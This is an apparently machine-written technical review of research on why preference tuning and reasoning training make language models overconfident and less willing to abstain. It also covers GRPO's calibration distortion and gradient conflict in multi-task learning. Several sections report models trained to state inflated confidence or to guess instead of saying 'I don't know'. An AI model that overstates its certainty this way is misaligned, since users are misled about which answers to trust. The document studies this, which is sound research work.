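One explanation for the harm is that the reward favours confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to responses from RewardBench, a benchmark of paired better and worse responses. They compared the rewards for the same response with a high score (7 to 10) and a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently rewarded the response more when its score was high, even if it was the worse of its pair. The same was true of a DPO model, whose probabilities imply a reward.

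During RLHF, the model generates responses that state its confidence, and the reward model scores them. This bias would give slightly higher scores to responses that state high confidence, so training would make them more probable. Because the reward depends too little on whether the confidence is justified, stated confidence would rise on both right and wrong answers.

Leng and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. They write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but in their results for this model, calibration mostly improved. The ECE of stated confidence fell in nine of the 12 combinations of six datasets and two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and the other for reasoning first.

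The main reason is that PPO raised accuracy more than confidence. Average confidence, again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, rose in all 12 combinations, but only by 0.2 to 2.3 points. On direct answers to CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, confidence rose from 92.6% to 93.7%, while accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%.

This is a weak test of the explanation, however, because none of the prompts in that PPO run included a request for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias towards high scores had little opportunity to affect training. In a stronger test, Leng and colleagues kept the same starting model and reward model but added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. By the same calculation, average stated confidence was then at least 96% in all 12 combinations. On direct answers to TruthfulQA it was about 99%, compared with 89% after ordinary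 PPO, although accuracy was only 44%. AUROC on direct answers fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 on every dataset, so the scores no longer usefully distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Leng and colleagues also tried two fixes. PPO-M trains the reward model further on pairs that differ only in the attached confidence score. The model learns to give more reward to the high score when people preferred the response, and to the low score when they rejected it. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation:

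adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the response with its confidence score removed, the average is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A response that scores 1 above average gains 0.8 if its stated confidence is 0.9 and loses 0.6 if it is 0.2. For a response that scores 1 below average, the signs reverse, so high confidence lowers its reward.

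Both fixes reduced overconfidence. On direct answers to CommonsenseQA, ECE was 0.17 after ordinary PPO, 0.12 after PPO-M and 0.05 after PPO-C. Accuracy was 76% to 77% in all three cases. On MT-Bench, which rates the quality of conversations out of ten, ordinary PPO scored 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87, compared with 7.34 before any PPO. A version of PPO-M for DPO also lowered ECE without reducing accuracy.

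But AUROC on direct answers stayed between 0.49 and 0.61, so the fixes mostly made the model state lower confidence and did little to help a user find the errors. This may be because both fixes use people's preferences in place of correctness. A polished wrong answer that people preferred would still earn more reward when the model sounded sure.

### How the training objective sharpens probabilities

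A second explanation requires no bias towards confident wording. RLHF does not maximise reward alone. It also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before preference tuning:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the tuned model's responses, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the known solution to this problem, in which the best probability for a response y is

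new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(reward of y / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. DPO has the same solution. For two answers, it means that training multiplies the old odds by exp(reward gap / β). Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the first answer's reward is higher by 1.

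| β | Odds multiplied by | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.803 and 0.197 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.917 and 0.083 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 0.99997 and 0.00003 |

Under the usual model for turning rankings into rewards, a reward gap of 1 means that only 73% of people prefer the higher-reward answer. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If two responses start out equally likely and 80% of people prefer one of them, tuning with a β of 0.1 raises the preferred response's probability to 99.9999% relative to the other.

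This sharpening makes sense if the aim is to earn reward. Someone who is 60% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia should answer "Canberra" every time, not six times out of ten. But the probability the model assigns to an answer then no longer estimates the chance that the answer is right, so a researcher who reads it that way will find the model overconfident.

How much preference tuning harms calibration depends on which answers the reward favors. Suppose β = 0.5 and a calibrated reference model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the first is right 60% of the time. If people prefer the first answer on every such question, regardless of whether it is correct, the tuned model raises its probability to 0.917. The answer is still right only 60% of the time, so the model is overconfident by 32 percentage points. If people instead always prefer the correct answer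 by the same margin, the tuned model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.917 when it is the first and 0.831 when it is the second. The model is then underconfident, because its top answer is always correct.

If polished and plain wordings are equally common for both answers, a reward for style alone concentrates probability on the polished wordings but leaves the split between the two answers at 0.6 and 0.4. A preference for polish therefore can't by itself explain the Mistral result, where DPO harmed calibration about meaning. Either the reward favoured some answers over others for reasons other than truth, or sharpening spread more widely than the formula requires.

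Xiao and colleagues describe another problem, called preference collapse. If the reference model already strongly favours one response, tuning preserves much of the imbalance, even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Suppose the reference model favours one response by 99 to 1 but 70% of people prefer the other. With β = 1, the tuned model still gives the less popular response a probability of 97.7%. Xiao and colleagues often found such imbalances between random pairs of responses from Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, possibly because longer responses have much lower probabilities.

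Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards the model for spreading probability over several responses, so that the optimum matches the reward model's preferences. In practice, they kept the ordinary penalty for responses to which the reference model assigns very low probability. On Llama 2 7B, the method reduced a measure of mismatch with those preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. They did not measure calibration, and this result is not evidence that it improved. Even with a perfect match, an answer that 73% of people liked would get a probability of 73%, however likely it was to be correct.

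Slocum and colleagues did measure calibration. They split the KL penalty into two parts, one for staying close to the reference model and one for keeping the probabilities spread out, and gave each its own weight. They used the same starting model and preference data as in their DPO run. As they increased the weight on spread, calibration error fell, eventually below that of the model before preference tuning, with similar accuracy. The result fits the sharpening explanation but is not decisive, because their method works much like raising the temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities and so reduces overconfidence whatever caused it.

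### Is the harm a spillover?

UltraFeedback covers many conversation and reasoning tasks, and Leng and colleagues drew their prompts from a general collection. Because the data are so broad, a higher ECE on MMLU could be a direct effect of the training rather than a spillover from other tasks.

The two explanations differ in how easily they would produce a spillover. The sharpening formula applies to each prompt separately, so it implies nothing about prompts outside the training. Sharpening on film reviews would affect legal questions only if the weight changes also sharpened the model's answers about law. That is plausible, because the model uses the same weights for every task, but it is a further assumption.

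A habit of confident wording could carry over more easily, since the same phrases suit any subject. The best evidence for this is the second PPO run by Leng and colleagues, after which the model gave inflated confidence scores on tests ranging from school mathematics to professional knowledge. But the model had explicitly practised stating a score during that run, so the result shows a trained behaviour appearing on new questions, not damage to an unrelated one.

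A cleaner experiment would start with one model after SFT and preference-tune it on a single narrow subject, such as which of two film reviews reads better. The pairs would contain no factual questions or expressions of certainty. Researchers would measure the model's confidence on legal and medical questions before and after this tuning, using the same prompt and the same method of measuring confidence.

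Two control runs would help interpret the result. One would apply SFT to the preferred reviews alone, to check whether the preference objective adds anything. The other would use the same pairs with randomly assigned preferences, to check whether changing the weights is enough to cause the damage. Repeating the main run with smaller values of β would test whether sharpening spreads to other subjects. Adding confident phrases to the preferred reviews would test whether confident wording also spreads.

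Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. In the nearest comparison, which used SFT, Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B separately on equal amounts of data from Alpaca and OpenAssistant, a more varied set of conversations, and found that Alpaca harmed calibration more. They attribute this to Alpaca's lack of variety, but the datasets also differed in that volunteers wrote OpenAssistant and a language model generated Alpaca.

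## Why do models trained to reason stop saying "I don't know"?

The most likely reason is that reasoning training rewards only correct answers, so "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer. This explains fairly directly why a model would guess on the kinds of problems it was trained on. We need a further assumption to explain why it would also guess about medicine or geography, though there is some evidence that guessing spreads to other subjects.

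Spillover is easier to detect with RLVR than with preference tuning because RLVR covers a narrow subject. If a model's RLVR used only competition mathematics problems, a question about where aliens live is clearly outside that training.

### Abstention before and after reasoning training

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 questions. To make some of the mathematics and science questions, Kirichenko and colleagues took problems from existing tests and deleted everything before the final question. They kept the intact problems too, so the benchmark measures accuracy and abstention on closely matched material. They then compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models behind them. These are the averages over the whole benchmark:

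| Instruct model → reasoning model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct → DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.66 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct → s1.1 32B | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.71 → 0.43 |

The average drop was 24 percentage points, not 24% as Kirichenko and colleagues describe it. The models lost about a third of their correct abstentions. The F1 score, which combines recall with precision, also fell.

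The reasoning model often makes up information that the question leaves out. One problem with information removed asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is three metres above the ground, without giving the ladder's length or any other speed. s1.1 wrote that the length was missing, but it then tried lengths of five and six metres, worked backwards from the answer options and answered 6√2 metres per second.

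Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made it answer. As the limit rose, accuracy improved, but abstention recall stayed flat on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 showed no clear trend on science questions, where its abstention recall was 0.63 at low reasoning effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high. Its recall on mathematics barely changed.

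The main comparison has two limitations. First, both reasoning models learned by SFT on worked solutions, which for R1 Distill came from the larger DeepSeek R1, and neither went through reinforcement learning, so the reward could have affected them only through the model that wrote the solutions. Second, the researchers added "Final Answer" after s1.1's reasoning to make it stop and reply. The instruct model had no such cue, which may have encouraged s1.1 to answer.

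A later study, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), avoids the second problem. It let models from six families write freely for up to 10,000 tokens. The prompt warned the reasoning models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was. They were still better at answering than at abstaining, whereas the instruct models were better at abstaining. This difference came mainly from four of the six pairs of reasoning and instruct models.

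This gap also widens when reasoning training improves the answers, so it doesn't measure lost abstention alone. Some of the pairs are separately trained versions of one base model, so other differences in training may have contributed. But the reasoning models abstained less accurately than the 83 people whose answers Tsvilodub and colleagues analysed. People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models wrote at least as much on the unanswerable ones, although the first quarter of the text was enough to identify what was missing.

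### Which training stage lowers abstention?

Tülu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a version after each training stage, first SFT, then DPO, then RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues tested every version, along with the Llama 3.1 base models that Tülu started from.

| Stage | Abstention recall, 8B | Abstention recall, 70B |
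|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| After SFT | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| After DPO | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| After RLVR | 0.51 | 0.66 |

SFT and DPO raised recall for most kinds of question. The exception was questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in the dosage example. Recall on these dropped sharply during SFT, so the 8B model's average did not improve at that stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few such prompts.

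Some of the improvement elsewhere may come from training on similar questions. AbstentionBench includes questions from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with, and Tülu's training data include a different part of CoCoNot.

RLVR then lowered recall, but only by two points in the smaller model and one in the larger. Differences this small could come from errors by the language model that judged the replies. RLVR also hardly changed accuracy, which rose by one point in the smaller model and stayed the same in the larger. Tülu is therefore only weak evidence that RLVR harms abstention, and we can infer little from it about the much heavier training behind a model like R1.

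### Training on mathematics, testing on facts

The most direct evidence of spillover comes from Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used PPO to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. Two were mathematical. The third, SelfAware, contains 1,032 factual questions that have no known answer, such as "where are all aliens located?" The training had included nothing like them. These are the refusal rates after training, where a refusal means replying "I don't know":

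| Model | SelfAware (facts) | UMWP (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three sets, but they had little room to fall because they started low. Averaged over the three sets, the starting rates were between 0 and about 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 0.30 on UMWP, so for its average to be no more than 0.2, its starting rate on SelfAware can't have been much above 0.3. Its SelfAware rate ended at 0.09, a fall of about 20 percentage points at most. Shi and colleagues write that training can cut refusal rates by more than 80%, but this is a relative figure, so even a fall from 0.10 to 0.01 would count.

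The scoring also counted a refusal only if the model put the exact words "I don't know" in the box for its final answer. A model that explained why nobody knows where aliens live, and then wrote "unknown" in the box, would count as having answered. Some of the low refusal rates, both before and after training, may therefore reflect wording more than a willingness to guess.

Even so, this experiment trained models on a narrow subject and compared the same models before and after on a clearly different test, which most of the evidence on SFT and preference tuning does not do. The results support a real but modest spillover in small models. The effect also depends on the training data, since adding unanswerable mathematics problems raised refusals on SelfAware.

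### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing earns p on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even if p is only 0.01.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. The average reward for guessing becomes

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is positive only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). Below that threshold, abstaining is the better choice.

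| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Abstain when the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Shi and colleagues used the reward in the first row. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks create the same incentive across the industry, since nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who uses these scores to choose between two versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses.

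Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and charge t / (1 − t) points for a mistake, which is the same rule solved for the penalty. (For a threshold of 75% they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

The training reward affects the model more directly than benchmarks do. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes attempts above the average more probable and attempts below it less probable.

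Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Three are right, four are wrong and one is "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Each right answer is 0.625 above the average, while each wrong answer and the "I don't know" are 0.375 below it. Training therefore makes "I don't know" less likely, just as it makes wrong answers less likely. PPO compares rewards with a learned estimate instead of a group average, but the effect is similar.

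### Why would the habit spread?

The argument so far covers only questions that the model has some chance of getting right. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, they all earn 0. None is above or below the average, so GRPO doesn't favour a guess over an abstention. This always happens with unanswerable questions, because no answer to them can be right. So the reward doesn't directly favour guessing on unanswerable mathematics questions, let alone on unanswerable questions about aliens.

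Explaining the damage requires assuming that the model learns something broader than the reward requires. It could learn to abstain less often only when a guess might succeed, or to answer every question. If every training problem has an answer, both policies earn the same reward, so training would not teach the model to prefer the narrower one.

Answering every question is also the simpler policy, because it doesn't require the model to tell which questions are answerable. The model uses the same weights for factual and mathematical questions, so a general increase in its tendency to answer could affect both.

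That is plausible, and it fits the SelfAware result. However, the format of the factual questions in that experiment probably resembled the training format, since they also asked for a final answer in a box. The model may have learned to fill the box without becoming more willing to guess in ordinary conversation. This objection applies less to AbstentionBench because its questions come in many formats, but the reasoning models it tested learned from worked solutions instead of a reward. They may have imitated those solutions, which nearly always end in an answer.

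### Overconfidence caused by the algorithm

A reward can be well designed and still produce an overconfident model if the training algorithm distorts it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found such a case in GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict the probability that disturbing a particular gene in a biological experiment, for example by switching it off, would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result.

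This reward favours honesty. Suppose the true probability of an effect is 0.7. Predicting 0.7 earns 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61 on average, while predicting 0.99 earns −1.39. But the results after training depended heavily on the algorithm:

| Algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
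| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| RLOO, a similar group-based method | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Bereket and Leskovec trace the overconfidence to one step in standard GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward, the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is meant to put all questions on a common scale, but it also shrinks large penalties.

Suppose a group contains two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9, and the true probability is 0.7. Without the division, the prediction of 0.9 scores 0.13 above the group's average if the effect occurs and 0.55 below it if the effect doesn't. Its expected score relative to the average is 0.7 × 0.13 − 0.3 × 0.55, or about −0.08, so training discourages it.

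Dividing by the standard deviation turns the two scores into +1 and −1, because in a group of two each reward is one standard deviation from the average. The expected score for predicting 0.9 is then 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training encourages that prediction. In a simpler simulation with known probabilities, GRPO drove predictions to the lowest or highest value available, 0.01 or 0.99.

This is a convincing explanation of the excess error on the trained task, because removing the division removed nearly all of it. It is a weaker explanation of why reasoning models stop abstaining, because Bereket and Leskovec didn't test other tasks, and Shi and colleagues saw refusals fall under PPO, which doesn't use the division.

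The distortion also occurs only when a question's outcome can vary, so that the same prediction is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A mathematics problem has one fixed answer, so dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight the problem gets but not which attempts training favours. The rise in confidence that Ma and colleagues found under GRPO in mathematics probably has a different explanation.

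### Evidence that reasoning models state their confidence better

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They tested six reasoning models, all with about 32 billion parameters, against instruction-tuned counterparts on six sets of 1,000 questions. Two sets tested factual knowledge and four came from difficult exams. The models chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

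The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, R1 Distill Qwen 32B and Qwen2.5 32B Instruct had almost the same accuracy, but the reasoning model had an ECE of 0.04, compared with 0.13 for the instruct model. Its AUROC was also slightly higher, at 0.78 compared with 0.77. In the other three comparisons, the instruct model had a better AUROC but a worse Brier score.

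Higher accuracy can't explain all of this. On NonambigQA, another set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than its instruct counterpart but had a lower ECE (0.21 against 0.25) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

The improvement seems to come from the reasoning that a model writes before it states its confidence. When Yoon and colleagues removed the detours and second thoughts from R1 Distill's reasoning on TriviaQA, the model's ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.16. With no reasoning at all, its ECE was 0.15, slightly worse than that of the instruct model, which was allowed to reason.

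Instruct models could also become better calibrated without any training. Adding three examples of this exploratory style to the prompt cut GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.15 to 0.03. So the finding shows that a model can better estimate its chance of being correct when it considers alternatives before answering, but not that reasoning training improved the model's calibration in general.

This is compatible with the loss of abstention, because Yoon and colleagues measured stated confidence, while AbstentionBench checks whether a model declines to answer. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still never abstain. For example, if it is right on 20% of the questions where it states 20% confidence, its confidence is accurate, but under a reward with no penalty for mistakes it should still answer all of them. A reasoning model's confidence may therefore have become more accurate while its threshold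 for answering fell.

The questions also differed. Every question Yoon and colleagues used had a correct answer, so the model only had to judge whether it knew that answer. For the ladder problem, the model has to notice that no correct answer exists. We can't predict from a model's good calibration on trivia what confidence it would state for 6√2.

The reasoning models were also poor at stating low confidence. R1 Distill rarely stated a confidence below 55%. On NonambigQA, it got only 49% of the answers right, and its ECE was 0.20. A user who ignored every answer with less than 50% confidence would therefore ignore very few, even on a test where about half the answers were wrong.

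### How often do frontier models abstain in late 2026?

The reasoning models in AbstentionBench are now old, and newer ones differ widely. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include abstentions and partial answers. A low rate therefore means that a model usually abstains or answers only partially when it doesn't know.

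Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the autumn 2026 leaderboard, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or about two thirds of the 32% it didn't get right. Claude Opus 5 was in between, with a rate of 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

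A model doesn't need to know much to have a low rate. MiniCPM5-1B, a small model that doesn't reason, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. But Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, as well as a low rate, so a strong model can avoid guessing on most questions it can't answer. Google and Anthropic don't publish versions of these models from before their reasoning training, so we can't tell from the scores whether that training made abstention better or worse.

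The net score corresponds to L = 1 in the derivation above, and the ranking depends on that choice. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 leads 68 to 59 if wrong answers carry no penalty, but trails 46 to 54 under the benchmark's one-point penalty. With a three-point penalty, Fable would score about 2 and Gemini about 45.

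## What has multi-task learning research found about tasks that harm each other?

Tasks that share a model can harm each other, but conflict between their gradients poorly predicts when they will. Around 2020, researchers proposed that conflicting gradients cause much of the harm and designed training algorithms, called optimizers, to remove the conflict. From 2022 onwards, several groups found that simpler training usually worked as well, and that conflict hardly predicted how a model would perform on new examples. In 2026, research on language models returned to a more local version of the idea, with mixed results.

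### Negative transfer

Researchers use multi-task learning in the hope that training on one task will help with the others. They test this by comparing the jointly trained model with one trained on a single task. If the single-task model scores 80 on a test and the jointly trained model scores 77, the transfer is −3, which is called negative transfer.

One training run can produce both positive and negative transfer. In *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022) trained T5, an early language model, on eight GLUE tasks, together and separately. Compared with separate training, joint training raised scores on four tasks and lowered them on the other four. The score on RTE rose from 59.3 to 68.5, while the score on MNLI fell from 80.6 to 79.0, although both tasks test logical inference.

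The outcome also depends on how much weight each task gets. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, consider a model that minimises

loss on the target task + λ × loss on the other task

They call negative transfer weak if it occurs at a particular value of λ, and strong if it occurs at every value above zero. A better choice of λ may prevent the weak kind, but the only way to prevent the strong kind is to leave out the other task.

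Damage from targeted fine-tuning is negative transfer only in a loose sense. The natural baseline is the same model before fine-tuning rather than a model trained on one task. More importantly, joint training includes both tasks' losses in the objective, so it counteracts changes that help one task but harm the other too much. When a developer fine-tunes a model on film reviews alone, no term in the objective penalizes worse performance on legal questions.

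### Conflicting gradients, worked by hand

A task's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, showing how fast the task's loss rises as that weight increases. Training takes small steps in the opposite direction. If a model takes a step of size η to reduce the loss on task 1, the loss on task 2 changes by approximately

−η × (g1 · g2)

where g1 and g2 are the two gradients and g1 · g2 is their inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. If the inner product is negative, the loss on task 2 rises. This is directional conflict. Researchers usually report it as a cosine, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of both gradients and runs from −1 to 1. Magnitude conflict means that one gradient is much longer than the other and therefore dominates their sum.

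Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced the best-known remedy for directional conflict, PCGrad. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other:

new g1 = g1 − (g1 · g2 / |g2|²) × g2

and likewise for g2. It then adds the two results.

For example, a model with two weights might have task gradients g1 = (2, 1) and g2 = (−1, 1). Their inner product is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1, so they conflict. The squared length of g2 is 2, so the new g1 is (2, 1) + ½ × (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5). The squared length of g1 is 5, so the new g2 is (−1, 1) + ⅕ × (2, 1) = (−0.6, 1.2). The new gradients sum to (0.9, 2.7).

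Plain joint training would use the original sum, (1, 2). With a step size of 0.1, the approximate changes in loss are:

| Gradient used | Change in loss on task 1 | Change in loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 alone, (2, 1) | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| Task 2 alone, (−1, 1) | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Plain sum, (1, 2) | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| PCGrad, (0.9, 2.7) | −0.45 | −0.18 |

The plain sum reduces both losses because its inner products with g1 and g2 are both positive (4 and 1). So conflict alone doesn't mean that joint training harms either task. In this example, training on one task alone, as targeted fine-tuning does, harms the other.

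PCGrad seems to do better than the plain sum on both tasks partly because its step is 27% longer. If we shorten its step to match the plain sum's, the changes are −0.35 and −0.14, so PCGrad makes less progress than the plain sum on task 1 and more on task 2.

PCGrad has a clearer advantage when the gradients differ more in length. If g1 is three times as long, (6, 3), the plain sum is (5, 4). Its inner product with g2 is −1, so joint training would raise the loss on task 2. PCGrad would use (3.9, 5.7), whose inner product with g2 is 1.8, so it would still lower that loss.

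Yu and colleagues argued that conflict does damage when combined with a large difference in gradient length and high curvature, which means that the slope of the loss changes quickly along the step. Under high curvature, a step can improve the dominant task less, and harm the other more, than one would predict from the gradients. They proved that one step of PCGrad reaches a lower total loss than one step along the plain sum of the gradients if the conflict, the difference in length, the curvature and the step size are all large enough. The gradients in the example don't meet the proof's requirement on conflict and length, but they would if g1 were about four times as long.

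### Do special optimizers beat a weighted sum?

Yu and colleagues reported large benefits from PCGrad, including a gain of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. The main alternative is scalarization, which minimises a fixed weighted sum of the losses, such as 0.7 times one task's loss plus 0.3 times another's. Scalarization needs only the gradient of that sum, whereas PCGrad and many related methods need a separate gradient for every task.

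*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared the simplest form of multi-task training, which gives every task the same weight, with PCGrad and several other specialized optimizers. The tests used three image benchmarks and Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks. With standard single-task training techniques, such as stopping early and penalising large weights, the simple method was not consistently beaten by any specialized optimizer. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes to predict, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the simple method per pass through the data.

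Kurin and colleagues tested the original claim for PCGrad on Meta-World's robot tasks. On ten tasks, equal weighting matched PCGrad once they had stabilised training, in part by putting the rewards on a common scale. They suspect equal weighting had performed poorly in earlier work because it lacked this scaling. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference wasn't significant.

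They also proved that PCGrad amounts to reweighting the losses, with weights that change at every step. In the first example above, its result equals 1.2 × g1 + 1.5 × g2. This explains why a well-chosen weighted sum might do just as well, although it doesn't guarantee that fixed weights can match ones that change throughout training.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested whether scalarization, which minimizes a fixed weighted sum of the task losses, could match specialized multi-task optimizers. They trained models to translate English into French and one other language, keeping the models small to make interference worse. For each language pair, they trained 54 models with scalarization, one for each combination of nine language mixes and six learning rates, and plotted the loss on one language against the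 loss on the other. When the second language was Chinese or German, the specialized optimizers only reached points on the Pareto front, the curve of best available trade-offs, that scalarization had already traced. With Romanian, which had far less data, scalarization with a mix of about 30 to 70 did better on both languages than anything the specialized optimizers found.

Kurin and colleagues found equal weights sufficient, while Xin and colleagues found that the choice of weights mattered a great deal on some problems. On Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, most of the best models were trained with less than a fifth of the total weight on labelling regions, because the loss for that task was about ten times as large as the loss for the other task, estimating distance. But both papers suggest that researchers had tuned the simple method too little. Xin and colleagues found that shifting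 a coarse grid of learning rates changed the results six to seven times as much as repeating a run with a different random seed. Published error rates for PCGrad on CelebA ranged from 8.7% to 10.0%, a wider spread than the differences between methods that the experiments were meant to measure.

Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, extended the comparison to larger datasets and a range of model sizes. They searched for good weights by training a dozen or fewer models in parallel, regularly replacing the worst with altered copies of the best. One of their benchmarks was DomainNet, which contains pictures of the same kinds of object in six styles, such as photographs, paintings and quick drawings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

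| Method | DomainNet, small model | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 46.8 | 91.2 |
| Tuned weights | 48.0 | 91.3 |
| PCGrad | 42.8 | 91.2 |

The CelebA scores were practically the same. On DomainNet, PCGrad did clearly worse than equal weights, but it wasn't designed for one task in several styles. Royer and colleagues also found that joint training generally improved relative to single-task training as models grew. For one pair of styles, photographs and sketches, transfer went from negative in the smaller models to positive in the larger ones.

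### Does conflict predict which tasks suffer?

A special optimizer could fail for its own reasons even if conflict did cause negative transfer. Other experiments therefore measured conflict and transfer directly.

Jiang and colleagues trained an image model on one DomainNet style, with the other five as helper tasks. Starting from the same half-trained model each time, they took one joint training step with a different value of λ, the weight on the helper tasks, and measured how performance on held-out images changed. The change was only weakly related to the cosine between the tasks' gradients, and negative transfer was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely.

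Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that conflict can act as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. A penalty on large weights does the same. Its gradient often conflicts with the task's, and it slows progress on the training data, yet it can improve results on new data. When they replaced the helper styles with such a penalty, they saw a similar pattern.

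The mismatch between the training mix and the test data was a better predictor of harm. For paintings, adding a small share of other styles brought the mix closer to the test images and helped, but a large share hurt. For quick drawings, any share of other styles hurt.

Royer and colleagues found that gradient conflicts on CelebA became more common late in training, while the loss was still falling steadily. How often gradients conflicted also depended much more on the learning rate than on model size, even though model size affected how much the tasks interfered. Conflict did sometimes accompany interference, however. Among the DomainNet styles, quick drawings stood out both for frequent gradient conflicts and for combining badly with other styles in training.

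Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) ran the most direct test in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*. They divided CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, into 20 classification tasks and picked three as targets. They trained each target with different random sets of other tasks, which changed how much conflict it faced. They measured conflict using the cosine between the target's gradient and the combined gradient. More conflict was associated with worse optimization, including a sharper loss surface, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more. But conflict had almost no correlation with test accuracy. For the fish classification task, the set of other tasks that conflicted most gave the best accuracy.

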